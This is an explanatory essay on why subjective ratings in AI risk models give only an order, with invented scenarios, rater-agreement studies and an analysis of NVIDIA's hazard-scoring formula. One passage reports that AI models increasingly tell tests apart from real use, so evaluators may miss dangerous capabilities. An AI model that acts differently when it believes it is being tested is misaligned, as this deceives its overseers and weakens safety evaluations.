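# Subjective scores in AI risk models: why they give an order rather than an amount, and how to carry uncertainty through them

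## How AI risk models turn judgements into scores

An AI risk model sets out how an AI system could lead to harm, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Governments, standards bodies and AI developers use such models to decide which dangers to deal with first and whether a system is safe enough to release. Some of the inputs are measurements, but many are judgements, where a person or panel looks at the evidence and picks a level on a short scale, such as 3 out of 5 for likelihood. A formula or table then combines several of these levels into one overall result. Chosen and measured numbers look the same and are equally easy to add or multiply, so it helps to know which kind a number is before using it in a calculation.

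Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe risk modelling as two tasks that belong together. The first is to build scenarios that trace the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the danger) to a harm, and the second is to estimate each scenario's likelihood and severity. They call an estimate semi-quantitative when it attaches numbers to descriptive categories. Their example is the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of impact against likelihood. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, also allows this approach. It accepts a risk score, a matrix or a probability distribution, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).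 A developer may report a risk simply as "moderate" or "critical".

### Why the inputs are judgements

A motor insurer can look up how often drivers crash, but data on AI harms are limited, especially for catastrophic risks. Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Counting news stories does not fill the gap, because press attention shifts between themes; *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats media reports as an early warning and not as a full measure of harm. For catastrophic risks, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence as mainly capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and expert assessments.

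Capability evaluations produce real data about the model, but not about harm. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its output, because it leaves out who would attack, whom they would target and how the attack would cause damage. The International AI Safety Report calls part of this problem the "evaluation gap" and warns, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. Testing has also become harder to do well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

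Engineers cannot make up the shortfall by reasoning from a blueprint, as they might with a bridge, because developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it part by part. Touzet and colleagues expect the resulting uncertainty about its behaviour to last as long as developers build AI this way. Outside researchers often know even less, because they have no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. The systems also change quickly, so incidents involving one generation are an uncertain guide to the next. Bengio and colleagues report that, in the year to February 2026, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour.

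Governments that act early on AI risks may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". The EU code, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the science does not yet permit a complete assessment. Assessors therefore turn to experts. The general standards for risk assessment recognise expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements, as a technique, though Ziosi and colleagues consider its proper use and limits for frontier AI underexplored. An expert who rates a risk 4 may have read every evaluation and incident report there is, but there is no agreed way to turn that reading into a quantity.

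### The parts of a scored causal model

Ziosi and colleagues give a small example of a causal risk scenario in which criminal groups with moderate resources attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. AI helps the groups collect email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing messages. Each step takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money.

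The first step in turning a risk scenario into a scored causal model is to list the factors that assessors must judge, such as how much the AI helps, how well the safeguards hold and how bad the losses would be. An assessor then gives each factor a rating, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Links record which factors influence which others. For example, better malware raises the success rate of attacks. A link can also have its own rating for how strong the influence is. A combination rule then turns the ratings into one result. Some AI frameworks add the ratings, some multiply them, some average them and others use a lookup table. Instead of using ratings, some researchers estimate a probability for each step.

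The result usually falls into a severity band, a named range such as High that triggers a particular response. Developers who sign the EU code similarly define risk tiers and describe the safety and security measures they would need once a model reaches each tier. Because the band determines the response, a small change in a score can have large consequences if it moves the result into another band.

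Three invented scenarios, P, Q and S, make the problem concrete. In each of them somebody tries to misuse an AI model to cause harm, and assessors rate the scenario on three factors from 1 to 5, where a higher number is always worse:

- Attacker uplift: how much the model adds to what the attacker could do without it.
- Weakness of safeguards: how easily the attacker gets past the model's refusals, filters and monitoring.
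- Weakness of response: how poorly defenders and authorities would contain the damage once an attack was under way.

The causal story is that the attacker gains from the AI model only by getting past the safeguards, and that the harm spreads further if the response is poor.

| Scenario | Attacker uplift | Weakness of safeguards | Weakness of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 3 |
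| S | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In shorthand, P is (5,2,2), Q is (3,3,3) and S is (2,2,1). In P, the model would help the attacker a great deal, but the safeguards and the response are both fairly strong. Q is rated in the middle on all three factors. In S, the model offers little help, and defenders would respond about as well as the scale allows. Someone with the money to address only one of the three has to decide whether P's single extreme rating is worse than Q's three moderate ones.

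### Four kinds of scale

Whether arithmetic can settle that question depends on what the numbers represent. The standard way to work that out comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members ended about as divided as they began. One member argued that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone could say what it means to add two sensations together. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed a way around this disagreement. It defines measurement as any assignment of numbers to things according to a rule, and sorts scales into four kinds by how far one can change the numbers while still using them for the same purpose.

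| Scale | What the numbers convey | Permitted changes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any swap that keeps different things different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Any change that keeps the order | Placings in a race |
| Interval | Equal differences as well | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Degrees Celsius |
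| Ratio | Equal ratios as well | Multiply by a positive constant | Kilograms |

Shirt numbers are only names. If two players exchange numbers, and everyone knows it, nothing is lost.

Race placings show the order in which runners finished, but not whether the winner was a stride ahead or half a lap ahead. First, second and third could therefore be numbered 10, 20 and 70 without changing who finished where. The numbers attached to the levels are the scale's coding, and replacing them with others that keep the levels in the same order is a recoding. Stevens's own example of an ordinal scale was the hardness of minerals. According to Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, people using an ordinal scale must be able to compare any two items, with ties allowed. Their comparisons must also be consistent, so that if A is at least as high as B, and B is at least as high as C, then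 A is at least as high as C.

Temperatures in degrees Celsius carry more information. Converting them to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which keeps equal gaps equal. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are both 18 degrees Fahrenheit. Ratios are not preserved, because the zero on each scale is a convention and does not mark an absence of heat. Sixty is twice thirty, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, and 140 is only about 1.6 times 86.

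Weight is measured on a ratio scale, which has a real zero, so only the unit is a matter of choice. A sack twice as heavy as another in kilograms is also twice as heavy in pounds. Interval and ratio scales together make up the cardinal scales, on which the distance between two numbers has a meaning. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) calls counting an absolute scale, because even the unit is fixed when we count, for example, the people in a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* also places probabilities on an absolute scale.

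Stevens offered a practical test for identifying a type of scale. If adding a constant to every value doesn't distort what the scale measures, it is not a ratio scale. If squaring or cubing every value doesn't distort it either, it is not even an interval scale. Squaring race placings of 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the runners in the same order, whereas squaring temperatures in degrees Celsius would make equal steps unequal.

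### The test of a meaningful conclusion

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of the numbers in it. The idea was already implicit in Stevens, as Roberts points out in a passage that *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* reproduces. A conclusion drawn from scores is therefore meaningful only if it would have been the same under every other coding that the scale allows.

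Suppes and Zinnes test whether two claims about the weather stay true when the temperature scale changes. The first is that the ratio of today's maximum to yesterday's is 1.10. If the maxima are 110 °F and 100 °F, this is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, where the readings are 43.3 and 37.8 and the ratio is 1.15. The second claim compares changes in temperature. If the maxima on three days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the rises are 19 and 20 degrees, a ratio of 0.95. The ratio is the same in Celsius because the conversion shrinks both rises in the same proportion, so only the second claim passes the test.

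A statement that fails this test can still be true. The ratio of 1.10 is correct in Fahrenheit, but then, as Suppes and Zinnes put it, the statement is about the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. Likewise, a claim that one AI risk scores twice as high as another can be true under the coding a framework's designers chose and false under another that would have served them equally well.

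Suppes and Zinnes apply the test to whole statements, so it does not rule out an operation such as adding temperatures in every case. Suppose the maxima on three days are 1, 2 and 2 degrees. The claim that the first two add up to more than the third is true, since 3 is more than 2. If the zero moves up by one degree, the readings become 0, 1 and 1, and the claim becomes false. The claim that January's average maximum was higher than February's also involves adding temperatures, but it survives every permitted change, because a new zero or a new unit affects both averages alike.

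Applying the test requires knowing how the numbers were produced. Marchant considers the claim that one can of corn was twice as warm as another. The claim is meaningless if people rated the cans from 1 (cold) to 5 (warm), but meaningful if temperature was measured from absolute zero.

Not everyone accepts Stevens's scheme. Some physicists, including Norman Campbell, denied that putting things in order was enough to count as measurement. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, by Velleman and Wilkinson, objects to using Stevens's four labels to guide the design of statistical software, on the grounds that this ignores both old criticisms and later advances in data analysis. Neither objection weakens the test much, because Campbell's is largely about who may use the word "measurement" and Velleman and Wilkinson's is about how to analyse data. Someone who agrees with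 either can still want to know whether a ranking of risks would flip if the levels had different numbers. Suppes and Zinnes concede that passing the test may be necessary for a statement to be meaningful without being sufficient, and a conclusion that survives every recoding can still rest on bad ratings.

### Doubt about the level and doubt about its meaning

Suppose one assessor scores the safeguards in scenario Q at 3 and another scores them at 4. They may have seen different test results, or weighed the same results differently. This is doubt about the right level, and evidence can reduce it. For example, another round of attempts to break the safeguards might bring both assessors to 3.

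Even if they agree on 3 from the start, they may not know how much worse a 4 would have been. A 4 might mean that attackers get through slightly more often, or ten times as often. Further testing of the safeguards in Q will not remove this uncertainty, because it is about what the levels of the scale stand for. Opinion surveys have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

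Doubt of this second sort comes in degrees, since people may know something about the steps without knowing their size. Such partial knowledge can help very little. In an example from Suppes and Zinnes, the lowest of three levels is fixed at 1 and the middle one at 1.5, and the upper step is known to be larger than the lower one. The top level can then be any number above 2, whether 2.1 or 2,000. Comparing steps can determine the values fairly closely when there are twenty or more items and no wildly uneven gaps, but a five-level rating scale has only four steps to compare.

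In a model with several factors, a 5 for attacker uplift need not be as bad as a 5 for weakness of response, even if the steps on each scale are well understood. Under risk management standards, different risk values should sit on comparable scales, as Ziosi and colleagues note, but scoring every factor from 1 to 5 does not make the scales comparable. Two assessors could agree on all six ratings for P and Q and still disagree about which scenario is worse, because one of them considers a 5 for uplift far more serious than the other does.

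## Why a rating usually gives only an order

In scenario Q, assessors gave the weakness of the safeguards a 3. Suppose their form labelled the five levels "very strong", "strong", "moderate", "weak" and "very weak". An assessor forms some idea of what moderate safeguards would be like, and compares the model in Q with other AI models they have tested or read about. They might find that attackers get round its refusals more easily than one model's, but that its monitoring catches more than another's. "Strong" seems too generous and "weak" too harsh, so they choose "moderate".

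The assessor can compare the safeguards in Q only with those in cases they remember. From each comparison they learn whether Q's safeguards are weaker or stronger. However many comparisons they make, they learn only Q's place in the order, not how far it is from its neighbours. Weighing a sack of flour is also a comparison, but it gives an amount in kilograms because it uses standard weights.

The assessor could introduce a unit of measurement at this step. If testers had attacked the safeguards 100 times and succeeded 12 times, the assessor could report 12% and would hardly need a 3. People mostly use ratings when they have no such count, or when the count covers only part of the question. For example, the testers' success rate doesn't show how often a determined criminal would succeed, and the word "moderate" doesn't specify how far to adjust the 12%. The form could also introduce a unit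 earlier by defining each level as a range of success rates.

Experts may rank cases consistently because they see them side by side. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares risk estimates from human experts with estimates from language models playing the part of experts. The humans' estimates rose steadily as the tasks an AI system could complete became harder, but the models' did not. This may be because the humans saw all the tasks at once.

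### Spacing, boundaries and comparability

People who call ratings "only ordinal" may mean that the levels might be unevenly spaced, that raters might draw the boundaries between them in different places, or that a level on one factor might not match the same level on another.

A recent survey shows how uneven the spacing can be. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds, showing them each other's anonymous answers in between. The experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The upper levels had these definitions, among others:

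| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

Level 3 covers roughly a hundredfold range of casualties, and level 4 roughly a ten-thousandfold range. This uneven spacing doesn't change the order, since level 5 is still worse than level 4, but it does affect averages. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both had a mean severity of 3.49, although the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and competition 16.6%. If a catastrophe counted as 50 instead of 5, the mean for dangerous capabilities would be about two points higher than the mean for competition.

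When raters draw the boundaries between ratings in different places, even the order can be wrong. Suppose everyone agrees that attackers defeat one model's safeguards in 30% of attempts and another's in 20%. Ann gives a 4, for "weak", only when the success rate is above 40%, so she gives the first model a 3. Ben starts "weak" at 15%, so he gives the second model a 4. The stronger safeguards now have the worse rating, although Ann and Ben agree on the facts. If either of them had rated both models, the two might have tied, but the order could not have reversed.

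Large surveys often have different experts rate different risks. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Part of the gap between two risks' scores could therefore come from who rated them. The researchers suspect that experts may be especially worried about the risks in their own field.

The table also shows why harms at the same level need not be equally bad. Level 4 starts at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty. Level 5 starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Anyone who treats a financial 5 and a physical 5 as equal is using $100,000 per death as an exchange rate, although nobody intended either figure that way. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and suggest that "authoritarian lock-in", which their scale also puts at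 level 5, might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Matching levels is even harder for factors such as attacker uplift and weakness of response, which have no quantities attached.

### How people read verbal labels

The best evidence on boundaries comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the report's writers had in mind.

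A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Some of the sentences they read were double negatives, such as one calling it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", which may explain part of the confusion. Still, 64% of these readers put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order.

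Letting some of the volunteers open the official table of meanings whenever they liked helped only slightly. Printing the range next to each term worked better. The share of estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who reversed at least one pair fell to 50%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than their official meanings, and printed ranges again helped.

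These were members of the public reading other people's words, and trained assessors using their own scale might do better. But specialists have also worried about risk scores, as in Hubbard and Evans's *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010). *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post by eight2late based on Hubbard's earlier critique, attributes the popularity of scoring methods to their ease of use and calls many common ones flawed.

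### Do professionals agree with each other, or with themselves?

The software industry scores security flaws with a standard method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. One question, Scope, is about whether an attack can reach beyond the flawed component. Users split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope for each of the five flaws where the researchers analysed it.

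Nine months later, 59 of the users scored two of the same flaws again from the same descriptions. 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band than they had the first time, and 51 of the 118 ratings changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy, though people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better.

Wunder and colleagues picked questions and flaws that experts had called contentious, so everyday scoring is probably more consistent than in their study. Their participants' comments also show that a user can judge a flaw as a whole first and then choose ratings to fit. One user chose an answer arbitrarily because it made the formula produce a low score.

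Studies of AI systems have found both very low and very high agreement between raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found very low agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to messages that the researchers had invented about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first practised and compared ratings in a 90-minute session, then used eight five-point scales with written descriptions of the levels. Only about 19% of the variation in ratings for severity of harm, and about 16% for likelihood of harm, reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from the raters and from error.

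The paper is inconsistent about which end of its harm scales is bad, so it is safer to rely on its result for another scale, which measured how clearly a response set out the limits of what an AI can do. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response was not presented as therapy and suggested seeing someone. More practice might not have resolved this disagreement, because each psychiatrist had a considered reason for their standard. Averaging their ratings would give those 163 responses a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

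*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, reports agreement at the high end of the range. Eight people answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula turned each person's answers into a severity band. Any two people's bands matched 92% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and raters would often have matched anyway if most threats belonged in one band. Still, it suggests that people agree more when each question is about something they can check.

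*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) supports this. Two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave 18 controls the same score and were no more than one level apart on 29. Most disagreements arose where a project's documents described a security practice but the assessors could find nothing that enforced it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which classifies 1,331 AI incidents involving children, reports a similar contrast. Coders agreed acceptably on the type of harm, but only moderately on how the system had failed and whether an incident was a worst case.

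The comparison of the 30 controls also shows how hard it is to avoid assumptions about spacing. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For ordered levels, the analyst has to decide how heavily to count a disagreement of two levels. Kappa for the two assessors is 0.58 if a two-level disagreement counts twice as much as a one-level disagreement, and 0.73 if it counts four times as much. The analyst cannot tell from the ratings which weighting is right, because that depends on how far apart the levels are.

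Agreement is also weakest around a rating of 3. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The scale's upper limit may explain some of this difference, since experts who would rate a group above 5 still have to write 5.

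Experts can agree on an order that conflicts with other evidence. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes an expert ranking of risks from language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares this ranking with reported incidents and finds agreement too low to rule out chance (kappa = 0.20). Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incident data. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts but second in the data. Reported incidents are an incomplete record, and experts may be thinking of future attacks, so neither list is clearly right.

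### Language models as raters

Language models' answers often vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. Models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not make 10% the right answer.

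*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) shows that close agreement between raters does not prove their ratings are accurate. Three models rated the severity of attacks on AI agents, using a scale whose levels correspond to particular actions. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. Yet all three gave every attack at the top level, 6, a rating of 4, because they rated the worst single action and did not account for a later step that made it worse.

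Models may also use a scale differently from people. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared five models with 50 security professionals who rated cybersecurity scenarios from 0 to 10. The models gave consistently lower ratings. This may reflect lower estimates of the danger or a stricter standard for what deserves an 8, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. A company that replaced its human raters with these models would see its risk ratings fall even if its risks had not changed.

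### Does the type of scale matter?

Many statisticians think the division into ordinal and cardinal scales causes more trouble than it prevents. Velleman and Wilkinson make the case with a raffle. Guests at a reception received numbered tickets as they arrived, starting from 1, and the winning number was 126. One guest checked whether her ticket matched, using the number as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. Another guest, with ticket 56, realised he had come too early to win, using the number as a position in an order. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that the type of scale depends on the question and on what else people know, and so is not a fixed property of the data.

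This is right, and it applies to risk ratings too. Checking whether any factor in P has a 5 uses the ratings only as names. Comparing the safeguards in Q and S requires an order, and comparing the totals for P and Q requires every step between levels to be the same size, both within a factor and across factors. But the guest could estimate the number of people only because she knew how the organisers had given out the tickets. An assessor who adds a 5 for uplift to a 2 for safeguards needs similar knowledge of where the levels came from, and usually has none.

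A more practical defence is that ordinary statistics work well enough on ordinal data. Velleman and Wilkinson describe simulations from the 1960s in which, for typical data, it made little difference whether a scale was ordinal or interval. Geoff Norman revived the argument in 2010 for the rating scales that medical educators use. But the argument is mainly about statistical tests, such as tests of whether two groups of respondents differ on average, which can draw on many answers. It offers little reassurance about risk models, which often compute a single result from a few ratings, because a small difference can move that result into another severity band.

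The defenders have a better point about scales with nearly equal steps. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the statistician John Tukey, who objected to throwing away most of the information in a slightly inaccurate measurement by "demoting" it to an order. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, also considers the distinction between ordinal and interval scales too coarse, and defines it by what researchers believe about their scale. An assessor who has good reason to think the steps are roughly equal can treat them as equal, then check whether the conclusion still holds if they are somewhat unequal. For most AI risk factors, nobody has yet given such a reason.

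### Scales anchored in quantities

The most direct way to make a rating express an amount is to define each level by a quantity. Many organisations use tenfold steps, so that one level covers losses of $10,000 to $99,999 and the next covers $100,000 to $999,999. The level number then works like a logarithm, because each step up multiplies the loss by about ten. A loss two levels higher is therefore about a hundred times as large.

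Levels that each stand for ten times the one below can be added meaningfully, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If both frequency and loss are rated this way, adding their levels corresponds to multiplying the number of events per year by the average loss per event, which gives the expected loss per year. Averages need more care, because averaging the levels is different from averaging the amounts they stand for. If level 2 stands for 100 deaths and level 4 for 10,000, the average level is 3, which stands for 1,000 deaths, but the ordinary average of 100 and 10,000 is 5,050.

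Tenfold steps are also coarse. BCS's *Risk assessment frames of reference*, from the British professional body for computing, points out that losses of $12,000 and $95,000 fall into the same level, though they could affect a business very differently. Combining levels increases the imprecision. If an event costs between $10,000 and $100,000 and happens between once a year and once in ten years, its expected annual cost could be anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000, even if both ratings are correct.

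Writing good anchors is difficult. When Saeri and colleagues tried out their scale, they found that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, so they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. This left no level for a loss of $50 billion. Raters also may not use the anchors. In the IPCC experiment, 41% of estimates still fell outside ranges printed beside the words. Anchors that match ordinary usage may help. Budescu reports that ranges based on how people already use the four terms agreed with about 40% of readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the official ranges.

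A rating can be read as an amount when someone can state the quantity behind each level and has checked that raters keep to it, for example by giving them cases where the answer is known. The ranges for the levels should also meet without gaps, and any calculation should use the quantities or their logarithms, along with the width of each range. Combining different factors requires either a common unit, such as deaths, or units that make sense when multiplied, such as events per year and dollars per event. Alternatively, statistical models of raters can estimate the distances between levels from many ratings, but only under assumptions of their own.

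Nobody has done any of this for P, Q and S. Their levels have only an order, so coding them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is no more justified than coding them as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

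## What adding and multiplying ratings does to a ranking

An assessor who adds the ratings for P and Q gets a tie, since 5 + 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 + 3 both equal 9. Multiplying them gives 20 for P and 27 for Q, which makes Q the more urgent scenario. Both results depend on coding the five levels as 1 to 5. If the codes double at each level (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the products tie at 64. If the codes are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50, because levels 4 and 5 are far worse than the lower three, the products are 200 for P and 27 for Q, and P becomes the more urgent scenario.

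| Codes for levels 1 to 5 | Sum for P | Sum for Q | Product for P | Product for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 27 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 20 | 12 | 64 | 64 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 | 54 | 9 | 200 | 27 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 64 |

All four codings keep the levels in the same order, and the assessors' ratings are the same in every row. A rank reversal occurs when recoding alone changes which of two risks comes out higher. Sums are no safer than products here, since they put P ahead in the second and third rows but Q ahead in the fourth, where the step from level 2 to level 3 is the largest.

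Averaging gives the same ranking as adding, because it only divides each total by the number of factors. Weighting the factors doesn't remove the problem. Counting uplift twice would put P ahead by 14 to 12, but the right weight depends on how much worse each step makes things, which nobody knows. A framework without explicit weights gives every factor the same weight, since it treats one step up on any of them as equally bad.

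### What each operation assumes

Multiplying ratings of 1 to 5 produces the same ranking as adding their logarithms, which are 0, 0.69, 1.10, 1.39 and 1.61. The step from 1 to 2 is then about three times as large as the step from 4 to 5. Raising a low rating therefore affects the ranking more than raising a high one, which is why Q ranks above P. An assessor who multiplies ratings to make extreme cases stand out may make them stand out less.

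Multiplication also needs a true zero. Adding 10 to every code raises every three-factor sum by 30 and leaves the ranking by sums unchanged, but it can change the ranking by products. With codes of 1 to 5, the product for (5,1,1) is 5 and the product for (2,2,2) is 8. With codes of 11 to 15, the same ratings give 1,815 and 1,728, so their order reverses. In Stevens's terms, ranking by sums needs interval scales with the same unit for every factor, and ranking by products needs ratio scales.

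Something like multiplication does fit the causal story behind P, Q and S, because the model's uplift would make no difference if the safeguards stopped every attempt. Adding ignores this, so a scenario rated (5,1,5) totals 11, more than Q, even if a 1 for safeguards means that nobody ever gets through. In that case the product should be 0, but multiplying the ratings gives 25, just below Q's 27, because the lowest rating is 1. Choosing the operation that fits the causal story only helps if the numbers are quantities, such as the share of attacks that succeed.

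The coding can also change which safety measure looks best. Suppose a developer can lower one of P's ratings by one level. With codes of 1 to 5, reducing uplift from 5 to 4 cuts the product from 20 to 16, and reducing the weakness of the safeguards from 2 to 1 cuts it to 10. Improving the safeguards looks better, although they are already strong. With codes of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50, improving the safeguards cuts the product from 200 to 100, but reducing uplift cuts it further, to 40. If each code is double the one before, either measure halves the product.

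### Which comparisons survive every recoding

P is rated higher than S on uplift (5 against 2) and on weakness of response (2 against 1), and the two are equal on weakness of safeguards. Any coding that keeps the levels in order will therefore give P a larger sum, and a larger product too if all the codes are positive. P dominates S, meaning that P's rating is at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one. Q also dominates S.

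Neither P nor Q dominates the other, so an assessor who can recode each factor separately can find a coding that favours either one. They can favour P by raising the code for level 5 on uplift until it outweighs everything else, or favour Q by leaving uplift alone and raising the codes for level 3 and above on safeguards. The only pairs whose order stays the same under every such recoding are those in which one member dominates the other.

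Recoding each factor separately is reasonable as long as nobody has shown that a 5 for uplift is as bad as a 5 for response. If every factor had to share one coding, a few more comparisons would hold whatever the coding. For example, (5,2,1) would always rank above (1,2,4), because both contain a 1 and a 2, and the remaining rating is a 5 in the first and a 4 in the second. The order of P and Q would still depend on the coding, as the table shows.

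Three factors with five levels each allow 125 different sets of ratings. One set dominates the other in 42% of the possible pairs. In the remaining 58%, which risk comes first depends on the coding.

### NVIDIA's formula for hazards

The chipmaker NVIDIA scores hazards in its AI products with a formula that both adds and multiplies. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give it as:

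Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first bracket stands for severity and the second for what they call observability. The levels have these codes:

| Factor | Levels and codes |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
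| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent faults 2 |
| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Scores run from 1 to 64. None of the five factors asks directly how many people a hazard would harm.

In an invented example, hazard A has a high probability but is transient, gradual, easy to detect and localized, so it scores 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4. Hazard B has a very low probability and a gradual onset, but it is intermittent, hard to detect and random, so it scores 1 × (1 + 0.5) × (1 + 2) = 4.5. If the three-level factors used the codes 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0.5, 1 and 2, A would score 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 and B would score 1 × 3 × 5 = 15, reversing their order. We can't tell from a word like "intermittent" whether it should count as twice as bad as "transient" and half as bad as "permanent", or as midway between them.

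Simkin and colleagues write that people perceive risk differently, so the exact quantity of a single risk gives little insight, and that understanding relative levels across models and types of risk is far more valuable. They do not claim that the scores measure amounts, but the recoding changed even the relative positions of hazards A and B.

The formula also produces fewer scores than its range suggests. There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 possible sets of ratings, but they give only 36 different scores. Above 40, the only possible scores are 48 and 64. The example in NVIDIA's template for recording an analysis is a model that could spread disinformation. Its score is 49 before safety measures and 5 after them, but no set of ratings gives 49.

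The number may be a placeholder, or a slip for 48. Even a fall from 48 to 5 would require a lot from the three measures in the template: blocking toxic prompts to reduce the hazard's frequency, limiting the rate of use to slow its onset, and watermarking outputs to make it easier to detect. These measures leave duration and predictability unchanged, so a score of 48 can reach 5 only if onset and detectability improve and the prompt filter reduces frequency from the highest level to the lowest.

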